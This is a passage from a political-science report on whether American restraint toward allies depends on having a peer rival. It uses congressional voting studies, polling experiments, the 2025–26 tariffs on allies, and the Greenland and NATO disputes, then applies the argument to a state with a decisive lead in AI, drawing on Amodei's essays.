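| All foreign policy votes | Kupchan and Trubowitz | 1898–2004 | Nearly three-quarters bipartisan in 1941–68, then a decline |
| Share of moderates in Congress | Kupchan and Trubowitz | 1898–2002 | Falls from the 1970s, faster in the 1990s |
| House votes on final passage | Chaudoin and colleagues | 1953–2003 | About 80 percent bipartisan, with no decline |
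| Important foreign policy issues on which Congress did not act | Chaudoin and colleagues | 1947–2001 | No clear increase |
| Party balance among sponsors of foreign policy bills | Chaudoin and colleagues | 1973–2003 | Steady, at roughly two sponsors from one party to one from the other |
| Support for an "active part in world affairs", by party | Chaudoin and colleagues | 1945–2006 | Small party differences, largest in the 1980s |

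Votes on amendments matter as well. The House changed its voting rules in 1971 and introduced electronic voting in 1973, and the number of recorded votes on amendments rose sharply. After 1970 only 30 to 40 percent of them were bipartisan. A rough formula shows what such a change can do to the total:

$$B = 0.80s + 0.35(1 - s)$$

*B* is the overall share of bipartisan votes, and *s* is the share of votes that are on final passage. The formula leaves out procedural votes for simplicity. In a hypothetical case where *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, *B* falls from about 58 percent to 46 percent, even though nobody in Congress has become more partisan.

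The estimated chance that a procedural vote would be bipartisan fell from about 0.7 in 1970 to 0.3 in 2003, the only trend that Chaudoin and colleagues could distinguish statistically from no change. They also found that bipartisanship across all foreign policy votes was 5 percent higher in 1992–2004 than in 1980–91, though that difference could be due to chance. A thirteen-year average can hide the slump of the early 1990s, but the comparison is evidence against a permanent drop in bipartisanship when the Soviet Union collapsed.

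The evidence from final passage also has a weakness, because congressional leaders choose which bills get that far and can take out whatever the parties disagree about. The count of issues on which Congress failed to act partly addresses this. It is based on the issues that newspaper editorials treated as important, so it can include bills that never reached a vote, though it would not include an embassy left without an ambassador.

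Neither side's polling evidence is very informative about attitudes toward allies. Kupchan and Trubowitz compare answers about the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1968 with answers about military spending from 1994 to 2004, but people who agree about one can easily disagree about the other. Chaudoin and colleagues use the same question throughout, but people can support an "active part in world affairs" whether they want the United States to act alone or to consult NATO.

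Kupchan and Trubowitz (2010), in *The illusion of liberal internationalism's revival*, rejected this reading of the votes and polls. They argued that the party gap had stayed wide under Barack Obama and that this confirmed a structural change. A later essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) counted the 678 foreign policy votes that a standard yearly record of Congress highlighted between 1991 and 2014. At least 90 percent of one party opposed at least 90 percent of the other in only 4 percent of those votes. The test is strict, since it excludes a vote in which each party split 85 to 15 in opposite directions, and a series that starts in 1991 can't show what changed after the Cold War. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a Congress that divided by party on everything.

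Chaudoin and colleagues seem to have the better case on what Congress enacted. Members of both parties voted for the World Trade Organization in 1994 and for enlarging NATO in 2003. But they admit that they measured only whether the parties agreed, so the parties might have been agreeing on less cooperative policies. They also conclude only that presidents can still build bipartisan coalitions if they want to. Bush needed no vote in Congress to reject Kyoto or to leave the ABM Treaty, so congressional support for restraint does little for allies if the president does not want it.

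### Whether a threat brings the parties together

The dispute over votes leaves open whether a foreign threat causes agreement. Comparing the Cold War with the years after it can't settle this, because too much else changed at the same time. The political scientist Rachel Myrick, in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), looked for evidence within those periods. She tested two ways a threat might create agreement: by giving politicians of both parties the same alarming information about an adversary, or by making people feel more American and less Republican or Democratic.

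Her first study used speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about thirty countries that had at some time set off a security crisis for the United States. For each country in each two-year Congress, a computer program predicted a speaker's party from the words used. A success rate of 50 percent means the parties talked alike, and 100 percent means they talked quite differently. Speeches can show disagreements that don't appear in votes. Between 2000 and 2015, the House and Senate held only eighteen recorded votes about North Korea, but members made 4,468 speeches that mentioned it.

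When Myrick compared each country with itself over time, the program's success rate was 1.2 percentage points lower during a crisis. When she compared countries within the same Congress, the difference disappeared. Crises coincided with more similar language in the early twentieth century, but that result comes from a handful of cases before 1940. If anything, recent crises have coincided with slightly more division.

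The second comparison does not fully test the threat explanation. If fear of Moscow made the parties talk alike about every country, comparing countries within one Congress would miss the effect. Her figures for crises since 1940 do show little division between the parties in the first decades of the Cold War, but the division begins to grow in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was at least as well armed as before.

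The second study used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap in presidential approval between the president's party and the other party. The gap narrowed a little during a crisis. By the next poll, typically a week or two later, about half the effect had gone and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Polarization in Congress and approaching elections explained far more of the gap.

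A crisis of a few weeks is a poor substitute for a forty-year rivalry, so Myrick also ran an experiment about China. In June 2019 she gave most of 2,500 American adults a report on Chinese threats, based on the intelligence agencies' yearly assessment, and gave the rest nothing. Republicans' and Democrats' views of China moved closer together when the report came from nonpartisan experts, but further apart when it came with a party politician's message. Neither version reduced people's dislike of the other party.

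A later experiment, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, used similar warnings about China from the Trump and Biden administrations. Warnings from either administration raised support for an assertive foreign policy by about the same amount in both parties, so the gap between them did not change. Hostility between the parties also stayed the same.

This is less damaging to the threat explanation than it first appears. Suppose that 45 percent of one party and 65 percent of the other support a policy, and a warning raises each figure by 10 points. The gap is still 20 points, but the policy now has a majority in both parties. The experiment can't show whether the new support extends to allies. A voter who wants to be tough on China may want strong allies to help, or may want to force them to cut their trade with China.

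The political scientists Joseph Bafumi and Joseph Parent predicted in 2012 that American politics would become less polarized as China rose. In these experiments, a Chinese threat does change opinion, but not in the way Bafumi and Parent expected. The experiments did not measure whether the threat has brought the parties closer on what the United States owes its allies.

### What fits the timing

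Party sorting, in which conservatives gathered in one party and liberals in the other, started at about the right time to explain the decline in cooperation between the parties. In 1945 Democrats held almost every southern seat in Congress. Republicans gained many of them in the 1970s and 1980s and held most by the mid-1990s, while moderate Republicans nearly disappeared from the Northeast. Sorting also explains why the parties cooperated less on domestic policy, where the Soviet threat should have mattered much less. Kupchan and Trubowitz themselves allow that historians may find domestic causes more decisive than geopolitical ones.

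Economic change may explain part of the record. The Northeast and Midwest, once the leading supporters of open trade, lost factories and began to oppose it, and in 2007 Congress let the president's special authority to negotiate trade agreements lapse. But job losses do not easily explain the resistance to the International Criminal Court or the nuclear test ban treaty, because the Republicans who led it came increasingly from the South and the Mountain West, whose members of Congress were by then the most reliable supporters of free trade.

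Evidence from other countries strengthens the economic explanation. Trubowitz and Burgoon, in *Geopolitics and Democracy* (2023), argue that Western governments opened trade and adopted market-friendly reforms at home in ways that undermined public support for the international order. This widened the gap between governments and voters across the Western democracies. The realignment of the American South can't have caused the gap in Europe. The loss of the Soviet threat might have, since it affected all of these countries, and a government that no longer feared communism had less reason to protect workers from foreign competition. The comparison makes a purely American cause unlikely, but it does not separate the effects of economic change from those of the end of the Cold War.

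For the United States, party sorting fits the dates best. The loss of the Soviet threat probably made matters worse in the early 1990s, and the brief recovery under Reagan suggests that rivalry could still bring the parties together somewhat. The attacks of September 2001 had an even shorter effect, and by 2003–04 voting on foreign policy had returned to its earlier pattern. Kupchan and Trubowitz answer that terrorism is the wrong kind of threat, because governments fight it with police work and covert operations that require little from most citizens. That is plausible, but the theory becomes very hard to test if its defenders exclude threats that fail to unite people.

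### Promises that last one presidency

Whatever its cause, the division between the parties weakens Ikenberry's argument that democracy makes American promises believable. Myrick argues that polarization erodes such advantages. She develops the argument in a book, which she discusses in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026). Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026) reports her view that policy swings further from one administration to the next, making foreign affairs less stable.

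An ally can protect itself more easily against a known hard bargainer than against a partner whose policy changes every four years. The United States changed its policy on the International Criminal Court twice in under five years. Since 2025 it has directed tariffs and threats at allies that the previous administration had courted. A government in Berlin or Tokyo that plans its defences twenty years ahead has to allow for either American party being in power, and can count only on commitments that both are likely to keep.

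## 2009 to 2026: American treatment of allies as China rose

The 1990s and 2000s tested how the United States behaved after losing a rival. China's rise allows the opposite test, because a rival grew while NATO, the Asian alliances and the WTO were already in place. The threat explanation predicts that Washington would treat its allies more gently, especially those most useful against China. The institutional explanation predicts lasting restraint and new rules.

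### Whether China is a peer rival

Lind (2024) compared China with the great powers of 1820 to 1990, many of which were far weaker than the leading state they competed with.

| Share of the leading state's figure | Median great power, 1820–1990 | Soviet Union | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 27 percent | About 44 percent at its peak | 130 percent |
| Military spending | 48 percent | Higher than China's | 32 percent |

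Elsewhere Lind puts the Soviet peak at 37 percent of American output, but that seems to be her figure for income per person. Her figure for China adjusts for lower Chinese prices. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about two-thirds the size of America's, still a larger share than the Soviet Union ever reached.

China trails the Soviet Union in military spending mainly because it spends only 1.7 to 2 percent of its output on defence, against 12 to 14 percent for the Soviet Union. If 2 percent of output gives China 32 percent of the American military budget, then 6 percent would give it

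$$32 \times \frac{6}{2} = 96$$

percent, almost the American level for no more than half the Soviet effort.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) doubt that China could easily turn money into military power. They call the current distribution of power "partial unipolarity", in which the American lead has shrunk but no other country can project force worldwide. They counted 13 kinds of equipment that a country needs to control the air, the open sea and space, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two. They consider the Soviet Union to have been closer to a military peer of the United States than China is. The Soviet army already stood in the middle of Europe, the planned economy favoured arms over consumer goods, and weapons were simple enough for most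 of the Cold War that the Soviet Union could match American ones quickly.

Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply posted by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, objected that a great power need not lead in technology. Russia and Austria-Hungary were backward by the standards of 1914, and the Soviet Union never came close to matching its rivals in technology overall. In *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World*, Walt (2023) argued that the unipolar order no longer existed and that restoring it was "probably impossible". He expected either a bipolar world or one with several unequal powers.

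China is a peer of the United States in economic size and a serious military rival in East Asia, but it can't yet challenge the American position worldwide by force. Brooks and Wohlforth agree with Lind that the American lead has narrowed, so the threat explanation predicts more American restraint toward allies on either account, though less on Brooks and Wohlforth's.

### 2009 to 2024

Under Barack Obama, American conduct mostly matched both predictions. In 2011 his administration announced that it would shift attention and forces toward Asia. It also negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement that excluded China, and Obama argued that the United States should write the region's trade rules before China did. This is close to what Ikenberry expects of a leader that foresees decline. But in 2015 the administration pressed its allies to stay out of a new Chinese-led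 development bank, and Britain joined anyway.

Donald Trump left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in his first week as president in January 2017. That December his administration named China as a rival in its national security strategy, and in 2018 he put tariffs on steel and aluminium from Japan, Canada and the European Union, claiming that the imports endangered American security. The United States also blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019. Since then a government that loses a WTO case has been able to escape the ruling by appealing, because the body can't hear the appeal.

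Joe Biden treated allies better. He replaced the metal tariffs on Europe and Japan with quotas that let in a set amount duty-free, and he organised a large coalition to arm Ukraine. But he kept the WTO's appeals body closed, and France lost a very large contract with almost no warning because of his 2021 submarine agreement with Australia and Britain.

Chinese power grew throughout these years, but American treatment of allies changed abruptly when new presidents took office in January 2017 and January 2021. A gradual change in the balance of power does not easily explain these reversals.

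### Tariffs on allies and the deals they produced

In April 2025, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on all imports and higher rates for 60 countries. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) describes these as the highest American tariffs in nearly a century. More than 20 trading partners responded by opening their markets or signing deals.

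The allies' trade deals with the United States were one-sided. Japan promised to invest $550 billion there, roughly 13 percent of its yearly output, and South Korea promised $350 billion, roughly 19 percent. In exchange, they got tariffs of 15 percent instead of the 25 percent Trump had threatened. The European Union also accepted 15 percent and promised $600 billion of investment and $750 billion of energy purchases, together about 7 percent of its yearly output. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) says European leaders accepted these terms hoping Trump would keep supporting Ukraine. He doubts Japan and South Korea will pay in full, since the payments stretch over many years.

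Trump had imposed the April tariffs under an emergency powers law. A federal trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but they stayed in force during the appeals until the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump immediately imposed tariffs under another law, which allows them for only 150 days. WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported on July 23 that he was replacing these tariffs just as they expired. The new tariffs, of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 countries, rested on a finding that those countries tolerated forced labour. Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) described protests from governments around the world.

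On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed a further set of tariffs, this time on 14 economies that it accuses of building more factories than the market can support. The law firm Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares the proposed rates with the ones the Court struck down. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) adds higher rates that Washington may impose if it finds a partner's commitments unsatisfactory. Some of the combined figures, in percent, are these:

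| Economy | Relation to the United States | Struck down | Proposed | Higher alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty ally | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| South Korea | Treaty ally | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| European Union | Most members are in NATO | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Thailand | Treaty ally | 19 | 18 | 25 |
| Taiwan | Partner without a defence treaty | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| India | Partner without a defence treaty | 25 | 25, or 17 with a deal | None |
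| Switzerland | Neutral | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Cambodia | Close to China | 19 | 18 | 25 |
| China | Rival | 20 | 20 | 40 |

These rates have little to do with a country's value against China. Japan and South Korea host most of the American troops in Asia, yet they would face the same rate as neutral Switzerland. Thailand would face the same rate as Cambodia. India, which presidents of both parties had courted as a counterweight to China, would face a higher new rate than China unless it signs a trade deal. China would still face the highest total tariffs on many goods, because its new tariff comes on top of 25 percent duties that date from 2018.

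The rivalry with China appears in the Trade Representative's reasoning. According to National Law Review, the practices the Trade Representative condemns include a failure to deal with excess capacity linked to imports and investment from "non-market economies", a term that covers China. Washington is using tariffs partly to push its allies away from Chinese suppliers.

By early December the rates were still proposals, with hearings due to start on January 25, 2027. The Tax Foundation, a research group, estimated that the new round would raise the average American tariff from 12 percent to above 14 percent, about where it stood before the Supreme Court ruled (Rainey 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*). Trump had by then changed tariffs more than 50 times in his second term.

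### Greenland, Canada and NATO

Greenland belongs to Denmark, a founding member of NATO. In 1946 the Truman administration offered to buy it for $100 million. Denmark refused, but in 1951 it signed a defence agreement that allowed American bases there. Trump wants the United States to own the island. According to Walt, Danish military intelligence warned in December 2025 that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him, then withdrew the threat within days.

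Truman and Trump could both point to a Russian threat, but Truman accepted Denmark's refusal to sell Greenland and settled for bases. The United States still has the right to bases there under the 1951 agreement, so rivalry with Russia or China doesn't explain why it should need to own the island.

Trump has also talked of making Canada the 51st American state. He justified higher tariffs on Canada by saying it did too little to stop fentanyl smuggling. He announced another 10 percent after the government of Ontario ran a television advertisement against his trade policy.

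Trump has told NATO members to pay for American protection and suggested that the United States might leave the alliance. In *Is Trump reshaping the world order?* (2026), by Sisson, Hamilton and other Brookings scholars, the former diplomat Steven Pifer writes that the administration's strategy documents present the United States less as a member of NATO than as a mediator between Europe and Russia. In them, the administration expects Europe to deter Russia largely on its own. In June 2025 the allies promised to spend 5 percent of their output on defence and related needs by 2035. Walt thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine did at least as much as Trump to raise allied spending, and points out that tariffs make the higher targets harder to afford.

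### Leaving international bodies

The Trump administration withdrew from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in January 2026 it announced it would leave 66 international bodies. It also acted against some bodies it could not control. When the International Maritime Organization was about to approve a charge on ships' carbon emissions, the administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against governments that supported the plan, and members postponed the vote for a year.

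Jeffrey Feltman, a former UN official writing in the Brookings collection, notes that the 66 withdrawals left the UN's work on peace and security largely untouched. The United States asked the Security Council to endorse Trump's peace plan for Gaza and a force against gangs in Haiti. The administration evidently still valued the approval of the one UN body where the United States has a veto.

In *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2026) expect a patchwork of regional orders around weakened universal institutions, and think it will be harder to reverse the longer it lasts. If they are right, lock-in can also work against Ikenberry's argument, because governments that build arrangements without the United States will find those hard to leave too.

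### Walt's three hegemons

Walt's 2026 essay describes three periods of American conduct. During the Cold War the United States was a "benevolent hegemon" toward its close allies, because its leaders thought the allies' well-being was essential to containing the Soviet Union. It sometimes put heavy pressure on them, as at Suez, but rarely tried to exploit them. After 1991 it faced no powerful opponent and became careless, paying little attention to what other states wanted. Under Trump it has become a "predatory hegemon" that tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, whether with allies or adversaries.

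The first two periods fit the threat explanation well, though Walt may be a little too kind to Washington in describing the second. He says that American malevolence was then aimed at adversaries rather than partners, but the United States threatened Japan with car tariffs in 1995 and cut military aid to friendly governments over the International Criminal Court in 2003.

Walt's reasoning about the Cold War does not fit the third period, and he doesn't claim that it does. He regards China as an economic and military peer, so by that reasoning Washington should have become benevolent again. Instead it became predatory, which Walt calls "exactly the wrong way to act" when there are several great powers. He attributes the predation to Trump's transactional view of all relationships and his belief that the United States has lasting leverage over almost everyone. He says experienced advisers restrained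 Trump in his first term, but loyal appointees now do not.

Walt's account of Trump may well be correct, but it makes a large exception to the threat explanation. If one president's beliefs can override the effect of having a rival, the theory can still guide what a leading state should do, but it can't predict what that state will do. Waltz made a similar exception when he blamed NATO's survival on American folly. Both men rely on leaders' beliefs to explain the periods when the United States did not do what their theory recommends.

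### Beckley's argument for coercing allies

In *A Free World That Works*, Beckley (2025) makes a case for hard bargaining that is separate from Trump's beliefs. He argues that the American-led order "has outlived its strategic purpose". Washington built it to restore ruined allies and contain communism when the Soviet Union controlled nearly half of Eurasia and communist parties won up to 40 percent of the vote in some democracies. Beckley says the order's success turned allies into dependents that cut their armies and traded with America's adversaries, while open markets helped China grow.

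Beckley wants a smaller coalition to contain China and Russia. Members would get better access to the American market if they spent more on defence, cut their ties with China in critical industries and opened their own markets to American goods. Allies that refused would face tariffs, less military cooperation or even the loss of American protection. He concedes that some partners might defect, but he thinks most countries need the United States far more than it needs them.

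His history supports the threat explanation of the Cold War order, but his advice contradicts the usual version of it, because he treats a rival as a reason to press allies harder. The two views differ over what makes an ally useful. In 1948 Western Europe was poor, so coercing it would have yielded little and made it weaker still. Today's allies are rich, and American threats might get them to buy weapons or give up Chinese suppliers. Such coercion can strengthen an alliance if the allies comply and stay in it.

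Trump's policy only partly resembles this plan. Beckley would reward the allies that contribute most, but Trump's tariff is the same 15 percent for Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Beckley also wants to deepen the North American market as the core of the coalition, which is hard to do while threatening to annex Canada.

### Defences of the threat explanation

Supporters of the threat explanation could say that a rival restrains the United States only if American leaders feel threatened, and that Trump does not fear China enough. He has suspended his trade war with China and, according to Walt, shelved plans to punish its security ministry for spying on American officials. Testing this defence requires a measure of fear other than the treatment of allies, such as military budgets, intelligence assessments or strategy documents. Trump's first term is evidence against it, because his administration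 named China as a rival in late 2017 and put tariffs on steel from allies a few months later.

Another defence is that allies matter less against China than they did against the Soviet Union. A war over Taiwan would mostly take place at sea and in the air, and European armies could do little to help. If so, Washington should treat its Asian allies better than its European ones. It has done so on territory and military commitment, since the threats over Greenland and the sharpest doubts about American protection concern NATO. But it has charged Japan and South Korea the same tariff as Europe and demanded much larger investments relative to the size of their economies, so the defence already looks false on economic matters.

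The best-supported defence is that a frightened ally obeys however the leader treats it (the last row of the calculation in the first section). Walt similarly writes that weaker states tolerate coercion if they depend on the leader's market or face greater threats from someone else. The European Union gave way while it worried about Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea gave way with China and North Korea nearby.

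Governments that needed American protection less were more defiant. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil refused Trump's demand that Brazil pardon a former president, and grew more popular. After Trump doubled India's tariff to 50 percent in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi flew to China to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, apologised for the Ontario advertisement, but set out to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within ten years and visited Beijing in January 2026.

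Fear therefore explains fairly well which countries gave in, but much less well which ones Washington pressed, since neutral Switzerland and well-protected Canada also came under pressure. West Germany is a harder case for this defence. It feared the Soviet army at least as much as Europe fears Russia today, and Washington did threaten it over nuclear weapons, but no president made it promise investment worth a large part of a year's output in return for protection. A defender could answer that West Germany had little worth taking in the early Cold War.

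The frightened-ally defence can't be shown false as it stands, because its supporters can say that fear of a rival produced both generosity in 1948 and coercion in 2025. To make it testable, they would have to rank allies by how exposed they are to the rival before looking at how the United States treated them. The defence would fail if the most exposed allies began to leave, or if Washington kept offering them better terms than it gave safer ones.

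None of these defences explains why Biden and Trump treated allies differently. Both had much the same allies and faced much the same China, which was no less dangerous when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The identity explanation also fits these years poorly, since Canada and Denmark are liberal democracies. Its defenders can say that the Trump administration no longer sees Europe as part of the same community. The administration's National Security Strategy warns that Europe faces "civilizational erasure" and calls for supporting resistance inside European countries. In October 2025 the US Treasury extended a $20 billion currency swap to Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, openly admires Trump. If a feeling of kinship still encourages American generosity, that feeling now seems to depend on who governs the other country.

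### Institutions that slow coercion

In February 2026, Maben asked John Ikenberry whether global institutions could survive a full American withdrawal (*John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*). Ikenberry thought they could, because they are "very hard to kill". The United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, though Trump can hollow out the alliance. Ikenberry expected the WHO and the trade bodies to continue, some with less money and others with more Chinese influence, until a later administration returned. Canada, Japan, Australia and the Europeans had their own reasons to keep the institutions going. He also said that the order was more likely to collapse than in 2018, when he had written that it would survive.

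This claim is weaker than his argument of the 1990s, which covered American restraint as well as the alliances themselves. NATO could survive until 2029 even if its members stopped believing that the United States would fight for them. He admits that future partners will worry about another president like Trump, and he thinks American promises will be credible again only if Congress takes back control of tariffs and security policy.

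The tariff cases are the best evidence that institutions still slow coercion. The Supreme Court made the administration start again under laws that require investigations, public comment and hearings. Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026) puts the European rate since July at 10 percent, so the ruling has given European exporters at least several months of lower tariffs. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in his dissent that other laws would justify "most (if not all)" of the tariffs, and the November proposals largely support his prediction.

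By 2025 the WTO route that the European Union had used against Bush's steel tariffs was mostly closed. American importers brought the successful case against Trump's tariffs under American law, a different kind of institution from those in Ikenberry's theory. Voters also applied some pressure. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly by campaigning on prices that tariffs had raised. But Trump can veto any bill that limits his authority, so the tariffs can continue without the new majority's support.

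An institutionalist can therefore fairly say that law delayed the coercion of allies and made it somewhat milder for a time. That claim would be false if the final tariffs matched the old ones and came without meaningful delay, but the delay has already happened. Schweller proposed counting broken rules to test the stronger claim that institutions keep a leading state restrained as its relative power declines. The count so far is evidence against that claim.

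The next test will come when Trump leaves office. The proposed tariffs would last four years unless Washington renewed them, and Ryan Majerus, a former trade official under both Trump and Biden, says the administration hopes they will remain after Trump's presidency. If the next president removes them for allies and rejoins the bodies that Trump left, Ikenberry's view of the institutions will look much more convincing. If a president who claims to be a friend of the allies keeps the 15 percent rate, Trump's beliefs will no longer be enough to explain the tariffs.

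## What follows for a state that leads in AI without a rival

Some people in the AI industry expect the technology to give one country, or one group of countries, a lead like the American lead of 1991. The history of American conduct toward allies suggests an argument about what such a leader would do:

1. American restraint toward allies depended on having a peer rival.
2. A decisive lead in AI would leave the leading state without a peer rival.
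3. That state would have no other strong reason for restraint.
4. It would therefore show its allies little restraint.

The first premise is about American history, and the third applies it to AI. The conclusion depends on the third premise, because a state with no rival might still need its allies' factories or value rules it helped write.

The first premise is that restraint needs a rival, not that a rival is enough to produce it. American coercion of allies since 2025 came while China was nearly a peer, so it is strong evidence that a rival is not enough, but it hardly affects the first premise. If anything, it makes the outlook for allies worse, since a leader might coerce them with or without a rival. Evidence against the first premise has to come from times when the United States had no rival and still held back.

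| Period | Premise it bears on | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1941–46 | First | Against it on rules, which came before the Soviet threat; for it on long-term aid |
| 1947–55 | First | For it, since aid and guarantees grew with the threat |
| 1956–89 | First | Little either way, since the rivalry also gave Washington reasons to coerce allies |
| 1989–2000 | First and third | Against both on security and trade law; for both on commercial pressure |
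| 2001–08 | First and third | For both on new treaties; against both on steel tariffs and NATO |
| 2009–26 | Neither directly | A rival returned, but restraint did not |

None of these periods bears on the second premise, which is a forecast about technology.

### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described the unipolar years as something to hope for. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and the machines that make them from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. Adversaries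 would eventually be better off if they stopped competing. The result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay ahead.

Amodei calls this an "entente strategy". The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes it, reports that the RAND Corporation uses the same term and that the idea is gaining support among American and allied security specialists.

Amodei used the phrase "eternal 1991" to discuss democracies and autocracies, not how a leading democracy treats its allies. America's allies had a mixed experience after 1991, and they would probably want any lasting version of that period to exclude what came after 2000.

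If Amodei's plan succeeds, it will remove one of the main reasons for sharing AI's benefits. The coalition offers those benefits in exchange for support against its rivals, and once the rivals have accepted the bargain, the coalition's strongest member no longer needs that support. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. But Eisenhower was competing with Moscow for the loyalty of other countries, so the precedent doesn't show that a leader would share as much without a rival.

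Amodei worries more about the leader in his later essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned of a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help design the next. If one country's military controlled such AI and others had nothing comparable, he wrote, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He ranked democracies second among the likely abusers of AI, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. But the limits he proposed for democratic governments, such as bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, mainly protect their own citizens.

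Amodei came closer to addressing the allies' problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members of his proposed coalition would freely share chips and chip-making equipment, defend one another with AI, and coordinate their safety rules, with each nation "retaining full authority over its own affairs". He does not say what the others could do if the strongest member stopped sharing. By this report's definitions, the plan is multilateral but contains little self-binding.

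In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up, and said that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He repeated the point in a sequel in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as being that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In 2024 the lead was supposed to end the competition, but by late 2026 Amodei also valued it because it gave developers time to be careful.

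Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a similar view. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. Their argument, like Amodei's, depends on the United States using its lead well.

President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Kumari worries that countries outside the American–Chinese contest will have less influence over the rules. China's *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

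### The inequality with AI

The inequality from the first section, *v* × *d* + *L* ≥ *c*, can show what the third premise requires. Here *v* is the value of an ally's willing help, *d* is how much restraint raises the chance of getting it, *L* is the value of the rules, and *c* is what coercion yields. All the numbers below are invented, and *d* is 0.3 in every case.

| Case | v | L | v × d + L | c | Result |
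|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most of what allies supply | 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 | Coercion |
| The leader still needs allied chip-making, sites and markets | 50 | 10 | 25 | 20 | Restraint |
| The same, but the leader expects its lead to be permanent | 50 | 0 | 15 | 20 | Coercion |
| The same as the second case, but AI makes coercion more profitable | 50 | 10 | 25 | 30 | Coercion |

The first two cases differ only in how much the leader needs its allies. With *L* at 10, the result changes when *v* falls to

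$$\frac{20 - 10}{0.3} \approx 33$$

so allied help could lose about a third of its value from 50 before restraint stopped paying. Restraint can therefore survive without a rival if the leader still depends on other countries for something important.

In the third case, the leader puts no value on the rules, so *v* has to be at least 67, which means the leader would need its allies more than in the second case. The fourth case assumes that AI raises the return on coercion, for instance by making it easy for the leader to read an ally's communications or disable its networks.

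The leading state also has to make this calculation separately for each ally. If it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, it might treat the Netherlands and South Korea well while coercing Portugal.

### What allies supply

The United States now depends on other countries for AI, especially for chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, including the leading American designs, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI.

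American export policy reflects this to some extent, since the United States bargained most with the allies whose equipment was hardest to replace. After restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, it spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to limit their own sales of chip-making equipment. In December 2024 it extended its controls to more equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had adopted controls of their own. The rule did cover equipment made in South Korea, a treaty ally with a smaller chip-equipment industry.

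But the tariffs of 2025 suggest that this dependence protects allies only in some disputes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all hold important parts of the chip supply chain, yet the United States imposed tariffs of 15 to 20 percent on their goods. None of them threatened to withhold chips or machines. Withholding them would have hurt their own companies and endangered American protection, so an ally may be unable to cut off a supply even if the leader could not do without it.

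The need for data-centre sites and foreign customers is weaker evidence. Data centres need large amounts of land and electricity, but American companies plan to build some of the biggest in the United Arab Emirates, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so the need for sites doesn't necessarily help allies. Foreign customers help pay for the development of American models, but a leader that could make most goods and services with AI would need their money less.

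Washington is also trying to depend less on its allies' factories, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Factories and their suppliers take years to build, so *v* probably won't fall quickly by ordinary means. It could fall much faster if AI became able to do the engineering that now gives Dutch and Taiwanese companies their advantage, and the American lead would also be greatest in that case.

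### How Washington treats allies in AI

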